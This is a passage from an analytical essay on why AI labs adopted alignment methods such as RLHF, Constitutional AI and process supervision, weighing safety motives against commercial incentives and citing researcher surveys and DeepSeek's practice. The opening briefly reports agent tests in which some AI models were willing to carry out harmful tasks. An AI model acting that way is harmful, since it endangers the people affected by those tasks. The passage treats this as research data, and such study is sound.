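The number of cases is also very small. Wang and colleagues had this problem in their agent tests. Among their first seven models, those better at recognizing harmless behavior seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 50% in one direction or the other. A history of six or seven methods could easily mislead in the same way, especially since nobody chose those methods at random.

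### When safety and product staff are the same people

At OpenAI, the alignment researchers took RLHF into the company's products themselves. At Anthropic, the researchers who published Constitutional AI were also building the company's assistant. These cases differ from the incentives explanation, in which a safety team invents a method and a product team takes what it wants. A decision to use either method could have come from concern about safety, hope for a better product, or both, sometimes in the same person.

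Delaney and colleagues point out that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left those values out of their analysis because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of research topics, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow. That is a sensible simplification for predicting what companies will do, but it means that their study can't distinguish the influence of a laboratory's values from that of its financial incentives.

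Asking alignment researchers does little to settle whether the cause is technical entanglement or laboratory incentives. In the survey behind *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 65% of them disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with some probability of advancing capability. One reader objected that both statements were so extreme that few people would agree with them. Researchers paid by AI companies, or whose methods have become famous, also have reasons to believe that the two goals are compatible.

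Companies outside this group give cleaner evidence. DeepSeek had no part in inventing RLHF, Constitutional AI or process supervision, so it probably didn't use them out of loyalty to the ideas. It came to rely more on AI feedback and gave up step-by-step rewards when they no longer justified their computation. Its reports do not describe keeping any of these methods for their original purpose of supervising systems that people can't check.
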